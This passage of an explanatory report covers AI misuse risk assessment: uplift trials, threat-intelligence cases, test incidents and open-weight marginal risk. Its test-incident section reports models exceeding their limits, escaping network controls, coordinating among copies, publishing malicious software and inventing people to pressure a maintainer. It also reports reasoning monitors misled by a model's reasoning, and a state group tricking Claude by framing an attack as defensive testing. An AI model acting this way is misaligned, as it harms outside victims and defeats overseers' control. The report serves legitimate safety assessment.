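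The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that average accuracy rose from a low base, from 5% to 17%, so even the novices with models usually got the answer wrong. The study also had few participants. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, which made up six of the eight sets, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who could program, did the other two sets, usually one task each. Although the ten gave many answers between them, they are too few to represent novices in general.

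For four of the sets, the researchers also had scores from experts who used the internet but no AI. Novices with models outscored the experts on three of the four. That comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

Models working alone often scored higher than novices working with models. Some novices evidently ignored good answers or asked for help poorly. An assessor who sees only the novices' scores would underestimate what a more practised user could get from the same models, and it is easy to practise. Safeguards also did little to stop participants, about 90% of whom reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused.

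The plausible range in this study starts almost exactly where the range for a typical laboratory task ends. The two trials do not contradict each other, because they used different tasks, people and measures. In a threat model, the larger figure is better evidence about steps such as planning and design, and the smaller figure is better evidence about work done by hand, so it would be a mistake to apply the multiplier of 4.16 to the whole path to a harm.

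### Bad advice and unpractised hands

One explanation for the laboratory result is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by doing and find hard to put into words. If clumsy technique stopped most participants, a better model would not have helped them much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that points to a second cause. The researchers read the participants' conversations with the models and compared them with their laboratory notebooks.

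They concentrated on one core task in which people first had to choose the right materials from a list and a method for combining them, a step that needs no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task, so the other 44 appeared to have failed in the lab work.

The notebooks showed that some participants had requested several materials, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41% rather than 21%.

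The models' advice was often wrong, as Hong and colleagues had also noticed for this task. The control group did at least as well as the model group on the final result, so the bad advice may have cancelled out whatever help the models gave elsewhere. The manual work was still difficult, and more than half of the people with a workable plan failed. The people who planned correctly were probably also more careful in general, in which case their 41% success rate is too high an estimate for everybody else.

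If a newer model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is generous and covers only one of the three tasks, but it shows how much difference better advice might make even if nobody's technique improved.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift, which seems likely for the planning steps. But this evidence is about the quality of the advice, and nobody knows how many novices would follow better advice correctly. Since the 2025 trial tested the models of 2025, an assessor should not use its result to rule out uplift from a current model.

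Researchers also disagree about how much reassurance the manual part offers. SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that people lump easy and hard skills together under one name. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic techniques within days under supervision or within weeks alone, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest ways to misuse biology require only the basic skills.

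The trial gives this argument some support. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells within eight weeks without a teacher or a model, though the organisers had expected the task to be hard. Other evidence from Jia and colleagues is less convincing. They cite the number of biology degrees that American universities award and the thousands of students who enter an annual biological engineering competition, but most of those people had teachers. Jia and colleagues also draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but virologists overestimated novices the most in forecasts of this trial. Fewer than 7% of the control group completed all three core tasks, which suggests that separate skills are easier to learn than a whole sequence.

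One remedy is to design trials from the start to find out why participants succeed or fail. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that compared OpenAI's o1 model plus the internet with the internet alone. The pilot was too small to produce a statistically significant result, and the researchers recommend studying how a model helps people rather than focusing on significance. Even a small trial can reveal where a control might stop misuse without hindering legitimate work, but it can't measure the size of the uplift well enough to replace a large trial.

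### Trials with experts

A trained biologist who gains a lot may be more dangerous than a novice who gains a little, because the biologist starts closer to success. Companies have begun to test for this on a small scale. When the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies in July 2025, only Anthropic had reported a trial with human users. Its groups had 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days writing a plan.

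To test Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons experience 16 hours each to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. Anthropic had set its threshold for concern at an average of fewer than 1.8 failures, and no participant produced a complete procedure.

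The differences between models are uncertain because the groups were small. Ten people who had used the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group that used its successor, but they had four days to use their 16 hours and the later groups had three. Claude Mythos Preview, working with software tools but no biologist, averaged 4.0 failures over five runs. The biologists therefore added nothing measurable to what the model could do by itself. Zhang and colleagues saw the same with novices, but it is more surprising in people with doctorates.

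In a second trial, ten similar biologists used the model to make plans for a catastrophe. External graders found no plan that both depended heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. They noted that the model elaborated unworkable ideas without questioning them. The trial had no control group, so it did not directly measure uplift.

Later exercises tested whether a model can replace specialist knowledge. In a June 2026 trial of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired each of six PhD-level biologists with a person skilled in using AI models. The pairs had to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant specialists and three were generalists, and two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. Anthropic called this the strongest sign from any single evaluation that the model might be approaching the company's higher threshold for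 biological and chemical weapons.

This is weak evidence for such a judgement, because generalists would take the top two places one time in five if luck alone decided the ranking of six teams. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better. But the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Together, the exercises suggest that the model narrows the gap between generalists and specialists, but they can't show whether the model closes it.

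Neither exercise included teams working without a model for comparison. Graders of the June exercise estimated that the work, which took 16 hours with AI, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without it. This figure is an untested expert guess. In the September exercise, seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model, but they had not tried it that way.

The September reviewers observed that users who know how to challenge the model catch its errors more often, while others carry them forward. Hong and colleagues suggest that this also explains the gap between benchmark scores and novices' results in the laboratory. If both are right, experts could gain more from an imperfect model than novices do, and a trial with novices would underestimate how much the model could help a trained attacker.

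In all of these trials, participants produced a document. Anthropic acknowledges that there would still be a large gap between having even a perfect written protocol and carrying it out. There appears to be no published randomised trial in which experts do dangerous or comparable work in a laboratory with and without a model. Luca Righetti, one of the senior researchers on the Active Site trial, explains in a post for METR that such a trial would be harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit. Success is also harder to define when the task is to invent something new than when a known procedure exists, and the work needs closer oversight because the results themselves could be dangerous. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting designs now.

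### Trials of hacking

Cyber trials are easier to run because participants can safely attack a simulated system and the computer records whether they got in. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three attack chains. Half had AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

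Most of the estimated uplift was statistically insignificant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains provide little evidence about uplift. Active Site had the same difficulty with its core tasks.

Novices gained the most on the early questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, more than a steady boost at every step. In the hospital example, this might mean that more people begin an attack, even if most still get stuck before they reach the records.

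Refusals slowed participants down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those who were refused needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, whereas the laboratory trial had the filters off.

By the time RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, its results no longer described what a novice could do. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND researchers describe giving the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which a model runs commands itself. With models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that nearly all the participants had failed. The total cost was below $20. The person running it needed no knowledge of hacking and mostly restarted stalled processes.

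Better models were only part of the change. Participants in the trial had up to eight hours and did the work themselves, using models as advisers, whereas the agent did nearly everything. Uplift can therefore jump when a product takes over the difficult steps from people. In laboratory work, people still do more of those steps.

Skilled people can still add to what a model does alone. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 40 penetration testers, who attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers paired them by experience, then randomly gave one of each pair a coding agent that ran a DeepSeek model. Over eight hours, the testers with the model made more valid findings and reached more of the network than those without it, although the best individual score came from a tester without it. The same agent working alone failed to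 get a foothold on any internal machine.

This result differs from those of RAND and of Zhang and colleagues, in which people added little to the model's performance or lowered it. The difference is probably because the participants here were experienced, the task was open-ended and the model was not among the strongest. A current leading model might benefit less from their help.

Yu and colleagues also counted actions against systems that the testers had no permission to touch, and these increased sharply among people with the model. Although no one intended harm, the finding belongs in a threat profile because it concerns damage that legitimate users might do by letting a model choose its own targets.

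### Trials take longer than models last

Active Site's trial ran for eight weeks, but Righetti reports that four people spent more than a year on the whole project. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues gave participants access to new models as they were released. This kept the trial current but changed the treatment partway through, so someone who succeeded in the last week might have had help from a model that had not been released in the first.

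The trial's results came out in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. Anthropic took less time than that to go from Claude Mythos Preview in April to Claude Mythos 5.2, which it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so they can't use a trial on this scale to decide whether to release a particular model. No one seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models yet.

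In a METR post, Righetti proposes running large trials in parallel with model releases, perhaps twice a year. Developers would still run quick tests on every new model. Each trial would show how well those tests predict what people can do, much as a thorough medical examination can show whether a cheap screening test works. Righetti also mentions a continuous trial that would keep recruiting people as new models arrive.

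Money is a smaller obstacle than the timetable. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding a model for participants to use is fairly simple. Righetti thinks the main shortage is of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation. AI companies could pool funds, or government institutes could run the trials.

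Between trials, assessors can update old results with less work by putting participants' recorded questions to a new model and checking whether its advice has improved. For cyber, they can give the old challenges to new agents, as RAND did. A large improvement would be a reason to start the next human trial early.

Twice-yearly trials are too slow for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight releases. For other models, Righetti thinks a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. The developer would need to have stronger safeguards ready by the time a trial found a problem, because recent filters for dangerous chemistry and biology probably took months to build.

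## Misuse and accidents observed in the world

Trial participants are volunteers who usually don't want to hurt anyone. Once a model is in use, assessors can study people who do, and see which targets they choose, which steps they hand to a model and where they get stuck. But nobody assigns these attackers at random to work with or without AI, and every observer sees only part of what happened.

### Who sees what

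| Evidence | What the observers see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Account monitoring by a developer | Requests to its own model, and the answers | Work done with other tools or models, and the effect on victims |
| Threat-intelligence reports | Selected cases, sometimes with the attackers' identity and targets | For outside readers, every case the company left out |
| Incident databases | Events that somebody has made public | Events that victims or companies kept private |
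| Police records | Crimes that victims reported | Unreported crimes, and often whether the offender used AI |
| Insurance claims | What an attack cost a policyholder | Uninsured victims, and often how the attackers worked |

Account monitoring gives the closest view of an attacker at work. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators flagged them. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that an attacker may use different models at different stages. Each company then sees only part of the attack, and that part may look harmless by itself.

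Insurers and the police see the harm but often can't tell whether AI contributed to it. An insurer that pays a hospital's claim after a ransomware attack knows what the recovery cost, but not whether the gang used an AI model. Police can sometimes find out from a suspect's computer, but only for the people they catch. Incident databases add few observations of their own. For example, the AI Incident Database's entry on a July 2026 accident at AISI relies on four reports.

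Few organisations can see both how attackers use AI and the damage they do. Google comes closer than most because it runs the Gemini model and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini use and Mandiant's investigations.

### A largely automated espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group tricked Claude into treating the work as defensive security testing, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own.

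Anthropic could observe directly what its model did, so this is good evidence that a model can do much of the work in a real campaign. The percentage is less certain because Anthropic could not see work that people did without Claude, so the model's share may have been smaller. The figure also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the group would have attacked without AI.

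States spied on organisations like these long before language models existed. AI made the spying easier here, mainly by reducing the skilled labour it required. That matters more to groups with few hackers than to a state that already employs many. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of actor the company investigated, including lone individuals.

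### Influence operations

Cheaper labour doesn't always bring more success. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian propaganda campaign. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for, and much of what the centre published was their own research. The operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. Some of the campaign's claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

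The people behind an Iranian influence operation invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). About a dozen outlets published or republished the articles. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these appeared to attract little attention.

Fake experts and planted articles are old methods, and AI made parts of them less work. The comments probably took the least work of anything in the Iranian campaign, but few people noticed them, which suggests that reaching an audience was harder than writing text. Two campaigns are too few to establish this. An official denial is also weak evidence of harm, because it shows that officials heard a claim, not that the public believed it.

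The Russian operators also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, explains that these updates gave information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Outside researchers who study only the published propaganda would never see these updates. An assessor should still treat any successes they report cautiously, because the operators had a reason to exaggerate to their bosses.

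### Criminal use

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, attackers used one stolen credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Some of the reported damage is based only on the criminals' claims about what they could do, such as controlling home electric-car chargers.

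Anthropic argues that AI has increased the speed, scale and depth of data theft and extortion. It judges that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This is plausible, and Anthropic's investigators saw the work, but they had no control group, so they could only estimate how much AI helped.

Access to AI models has also become a new target for theft. Criminals who obtain a company's access can sell it or run their own attacks at the company's expense, and the activity appears to come from the company. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model and did not succeed.

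These cases are a reason to revise the hospital threat model. Its table lists the need for an unknown software flaw as the gang's main obstacle, but most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with compromised login credentials. A gang that gets a hospital employee's credentials may not need a flaw, so strong login checks and monitoring become more important. Small hospitals may also be losing a protection that the table doesn't mention. A gang might once have needed too long to understand an unusual records program, but according to Anthropic, AI makes unfamiliar systems easy to work out.

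In May 2026 Google reported that it had identified an attacker using a zero-day exploit (one for a previously unknown flaw) that it believed was developed with AI, the first such case it had found. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. Attackers had zero-day exploits before AI, so the harm is not new, but more people can cause it if groups that used to buy exploits can now build them. A single case can't show how common this is, and investigators often have to infer how an attacker wrote an exploit.

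OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia. Romance scams are much older than AI, but this network used an automated chatbot for some of the conversation. Scammers who don't have to type every message can deceive more people at once.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models had acted against real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests. Meta reported a similar case, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The testers had asked for attacks on simulated or isolated targets, and nobody had told the models to attack the real victims.

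OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that got around the controls separating them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to a test. An unreleased research model did most of this. Copies of it that were meant to work alone found ways to exchange messages, divided up the work and sometimes adopted one another's goals. Axios reports that the models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and could read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI.

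An OpenAI team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant it was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI had the records that explained it, but did not connect it to its own models until 20 July.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it first identified as affected, and neither had noticed anything. It later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

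At first, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test setups, because the models had written that they believed their surroundings were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the victims were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise.

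At AISI, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the test's limits, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

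Unlike most reports of misuse, these incidents come with a known number of runs. Anthropic's first search found six runs in which a model had attacked a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's runs of Claude Mythos 5, the figure was nine in 43, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Different conditions probably explain much of the gap. Anthropic counted every run in which a model might have had internet access, while AISI ran a hard challenge repeatedly with access switched on. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, where most people aren't asking for a cyberattack and the developer's safeguards are on. AISI found no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests.

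### Threat models without a human attacker

The chance that a person attempts an attack depends on how many people have the motive and the means, but in the test incidents it depended on how many runs there were and how often a stuck model went beyond its limits. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed among themselves. An assessor should therefore test what a model does when no permitted solution exists. Anthropic has since added such a test to its pre-release checks.

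The victims in these incidents were not chosen for money or politics. One was a company that happened to share its name with a fictional target. A model might break into a hospital for a similarly accidental reason, and controls on ransom payments or the threat of prison would not prevent it. Patches, login checks and network monitoring protect against attacks by both people and models.

Assessors also can't assume that a model acts alone or that its written reasoning will reveal what it is doing. The OpenAI models pooled their discoveries and probably achieved more than each would have separately. When Anthropic tried new monitors on its own incidents, the ones that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

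Harm can also occur earlier than many threat models cover, while laboratories are still testing whether a model is safe to release. In these cases, the tests put outsiders at risk. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

### What the observers miss

None of these records include misuse that succeeded unnoticed, so the people in threat reports may be less careful than those who escape detection. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate left parts of their own systems exposed, and the Russian propagandists wrote their internal updates with ChatGPT. A politically motivated hacker who attacked European parties and media was harder to spot, because they worked for a month entirely through stolen access to AI models, which mixed their traffic with that of the legitimate owners.

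Companies also choose which incidents to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, so they can't show what most misuse looks like. A company also has more reason to publicise an attack it stopped than one it missed. Laws that require companies to report incidents may correct some of this bias. The first explanation of an incident can also be too favourable to the company or its model, as Anthropic's was in July.

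No developer can monitor an open-weight model on an attacker's own computer. If a laboratory tightens its safeguards and criminals move to such a model, the laboratory's count of misuse falls even though total harm may not. In its September report, Anthropic says that only one of its misuse cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. In that case, somebody illicitly used a model's answers to train another model. Anthropic's safeguards may be the reason there were so few cases, but perhaps few criminals had access, weaker models were good enough for them, or Anthropic did not detect the misuse.

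Most counts also lack a denominator. An assessor can't turn Anthropic's 832 banned accounts into a rate without knowing how many accounts the company screened and what share of misuse it caught. If the number of bans doubled in a year, misuse might have doubled, but the company might also have gained customers or improved its detection. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the number of accounts they screen and having staff imitate misuse to measure how often their monitoring detects it.

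The lack of a denominator also makes conclusions about attackers less certain. Anthropic found that skill at coordinating AI agents and tools now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. If this is true of attackers generally, descriptions of threat actors need to include this coordination skill. But Anthropic studied only accounts that it had caught, and people who run large automated operations may be easier to catch.

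### What an absence of attacks can show

A quiet period is more reassuring if a dangerous model would have caused harm often. In an invented example, police record 1,000 invoice frauds a month, and an assessor predicts that a new model will raise the number to 1,200. If the frauds are independent, chance typically moves the monthly count by about √1,000, or 32, so an increase of 200 would be obvious within a month. If the count stays near 1,000, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, unless something else, such as better checks by banks, offset the increase.

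If the share of victims who report fraud stays the same, incomplete reporting only delays the detection of a rise. When victims report one fraud in ten, a rise from 1,000 to 1,200 frauds a month appears as a rise from 100 to 120 reports, against a typical fluctuation of 10. A few months of data would normally be enough to detect it.

Suppose that a catastrophic attack has a 1% chance of occurring each year without the model and a 3% chance with it. The chance of two years without an attack is 98% in the first case and 94% in the second. After two such years, someone who initially thought it equally likely that the model had tripled the risk or left it unchanged would still see a 49% chance that it had tripled the risk. At a risk of 3% a year, the chance of having had no attack would take about 98 years to fall to one in 20, and the models and defences would have changed many times by then.

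For rare harms, assessors can learn more from failed attempts and the early steps of an attack than from records of losses. The incident at AISI did no known damage, so it would not appear in such a record. But AISI judged that in several cases the attempt came close to succeeding, and that the outcome depended on people being alert. An assessor can use that information to estimate what would happen if a model made the same attempt on a project with a less careful maintainer.

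## Assessing a capability that is already public and still changing

In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December, AISI (2026) reported that the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks with stronger security. People who have downloaded the model will keep that ability whatever an assessment finds.

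An assessment can still change what others do after a capability is public. Software makers and hospitals can learn which attacks have become easy and what to fix first. A developer can find out whether its next model would add to the danger or only match what is already freely available. Governments can check whether restrictions on closed models still protect anyone. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still well behind the best closed US models. The safeguards on closed models were therefore still keeping some capabilities from attackers at that point.

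### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for judging how much risk a downloadable model adds. It applies the method to automated flaw-finding, the capability in the hospital example, and concludes that the added risk was low. Several of its 25 authors worked for organisations that release such models.

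The evidence has changed since then. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for a web browser into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before the repaired version reached users. The table shows the 2024 answers beside those an assessor might give now.

| Step | Answer in February 2024 | Revision for late 2026 |
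|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individuals, small groups or states find software flaws automatically | Add building the exploit, which models can now also do |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws | Still true, and closed models have made these tools stronger |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own scans | The same, but repairs now lag behind discoveries |
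| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of criminals using an open model this way | Lee's demonstration shows the ability, though not criminal use |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Defenders can run the same models and know their own systems better | True of large firms, doubtful for a small hospital |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | Depends on who gets early access and how fast they patch |

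The 2024 conclusion relied heavily on the assumption in the last row. That assumption may still hold for a bank with a security team, but a hospital that waits months for its supplier to issue a patch gains little from the supplier's better tools. In October 2026 a run of serious software flaws came to light, and Lambert (2026) reconsidered the issue in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert's best guess was that defenders had put more people and money into patching, and that the strain on emergency response teams was a sign that the system was working. An assessor could test this hopeful reading by measuring how long repairs take.

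The method doesn't always favour openness. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to sexual images made without the subject's consent, they found considerable marginal risk. People without technical skills could use open models adapted to depict a particular person, the models could run on a phone, and users could easily get round any safeguards. The researchers also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some steps. Those studies might have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

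An assessor can also choose other baselines, such as the same model offered only through the developer's servers. That comparison requires an honest estimate of how often a closed model's safeguards fail. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only known dangers and doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

### Ten small increases

Using the previous release as the baseline can hide a growing danger. Suppose attacks on small hospitals cause $20 million of damage a year, as in the earlier invented example, and each new open-weight model raises the damage by 10%. The first model adds $2 million. Its developer can truthfully report a small effect, and so can every later developer that uses this baseline. After ten releases, the yearly damage is $20 million × 1.1^10, or about $52 million, which is about 2.6 times the original amount.

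Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models.

Human trials can't reliably detect small improvements from one model to the next. The Active Site trial would have needed about 350 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate and, on the same assumptions, about 25,000 to detect a 10% increase. A developer that compares a new model with the previous one in a trial of normal size will therefore usually find no significant difference, whether or not the new model is slightly more capable.

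The remedy is to compare every model with the tools available on a fixed date as well. Measured from the start, the increases in the example are 10%, 21%, 33% and so on, and the eighth release brings the damage to more than double its original level. Anthropic uses 2023 tools as a fixed baseline for chemical and biological weapons. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets a similar baseline, based on whether anyone could cause a given catastrophe with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. Because that baseline excludes general-purpose AI, new models can't raise it.

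A fixed reference date gets harder to use over time, because defences and criminal methods change for reasons unrelated to AI, and volunteers who work as people did in 2023 become harder to find. Open-weight models help a little, because an assessor can keep a copy of one from the reference date and run it on every new test.

Comparison with a fixed date also doesn't show what a developer would achieve by withholding a model. In the example, once nine models are public, withholding the tenth prevents only $4.7 million of the $32 million increase. The latest public model is the right comparison for deciding whether to withhold the next one. The comparison with the fixed date shows how much more protection hospitals need, and whether developers should agree on a common limit.

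### Beam and Kimi K3

The US company Reflection assessed Beam, its first open-weight model, against a moving baseline in November 2026. It rated Beam's biological-weapons risk "Limited" because the model's contribution was "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline".

Part of the evidence was a small trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Twenty people without a scientific or technical education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, which was already public. An expert scored the plans against 14 requirements, and nobody did any laboratory work.

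The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material help with biological weapons. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no group working without a model. It was also too small to rule out occasional successes. If a quarter of such novices could get a high score with Beam, a group of ten would still produce no high scores about one time in 18. The one high score with Kimi K3 is a reason to run a larger trial.

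The narrower conclusion, that Beam adds little to what people could already download, has better support because it also rests on tests of the models alone. Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models:

- On two tests of general biology, Beam came eighth of the 13.
- On a virology test it tied for third, and on a test about dangerous human pathogens it came first, with 61% against 60.7% for the next model.
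- On a task that involved getting past a biosecurity check, it came eleventh on average but fifth when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts.

Beam is within the existing range, though near the top on the questions most closely related to the danger. The best-of-three result also matters because an attacker can make several attempts and keep the one that works.

The comparison does not show whether the existing range is safe. All 13 models beat the expert reference score of 31% on the pathogen test. If Kimi K3 had already made an attack much easier, an equally helpful model would still be rated "Limited".

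The comparison may also change after release. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk biology requests in one test, while ten of the other models refused 35.9% or fewer. Refusals could partly explain why its users scored lower, and people who download the model can train it to stop refusing. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the most dangerous version that a well-resourced user could make from the weights. Attackers could also use Beam and Kimi K3 together, which no participant in the trial could do.

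### How long a restriction lasts

When a developer restricts a closed model, others can still build a similar one and publish it. The usual estimate of how long this takes is the lag between closed and open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability to when the open-weight model became downloadable. The gap was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and for other flagship models it ranged from 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) to 175 days (Amazon Ergo). Epoch AI put the average general lag at four months between January and May 2026.

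The lag in cyber capabilities seems to be longer. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with the closed models on an Epoch AI index. In December, AISI found that the gap had broadly held but that the capability available to everyone had risen.

Results also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Some developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. If so, the longer estimate better reflects how far behind open models are on unfamiliar work, such as attacking unusual hospital software.

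These figures are measured from the public release of a closed model, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The time useful to defenders starts when they get access or a warning. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro became downloadable on 4 November. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview was, defenders had just under seven months before anyone could download a comparable model.

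Seven months is long enough to repair a widely used operating system, but it may not be long enough for a small software company to fix its records program and persuade every hospital to install the update. The assessment also has to fit into those seven months. Active Site took almost eight months after its first laboratory session to publish its results, so a similar trial that started on the day of a closed release could finish after open-weight models had caught up.

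### Rebuilding a tool from its description

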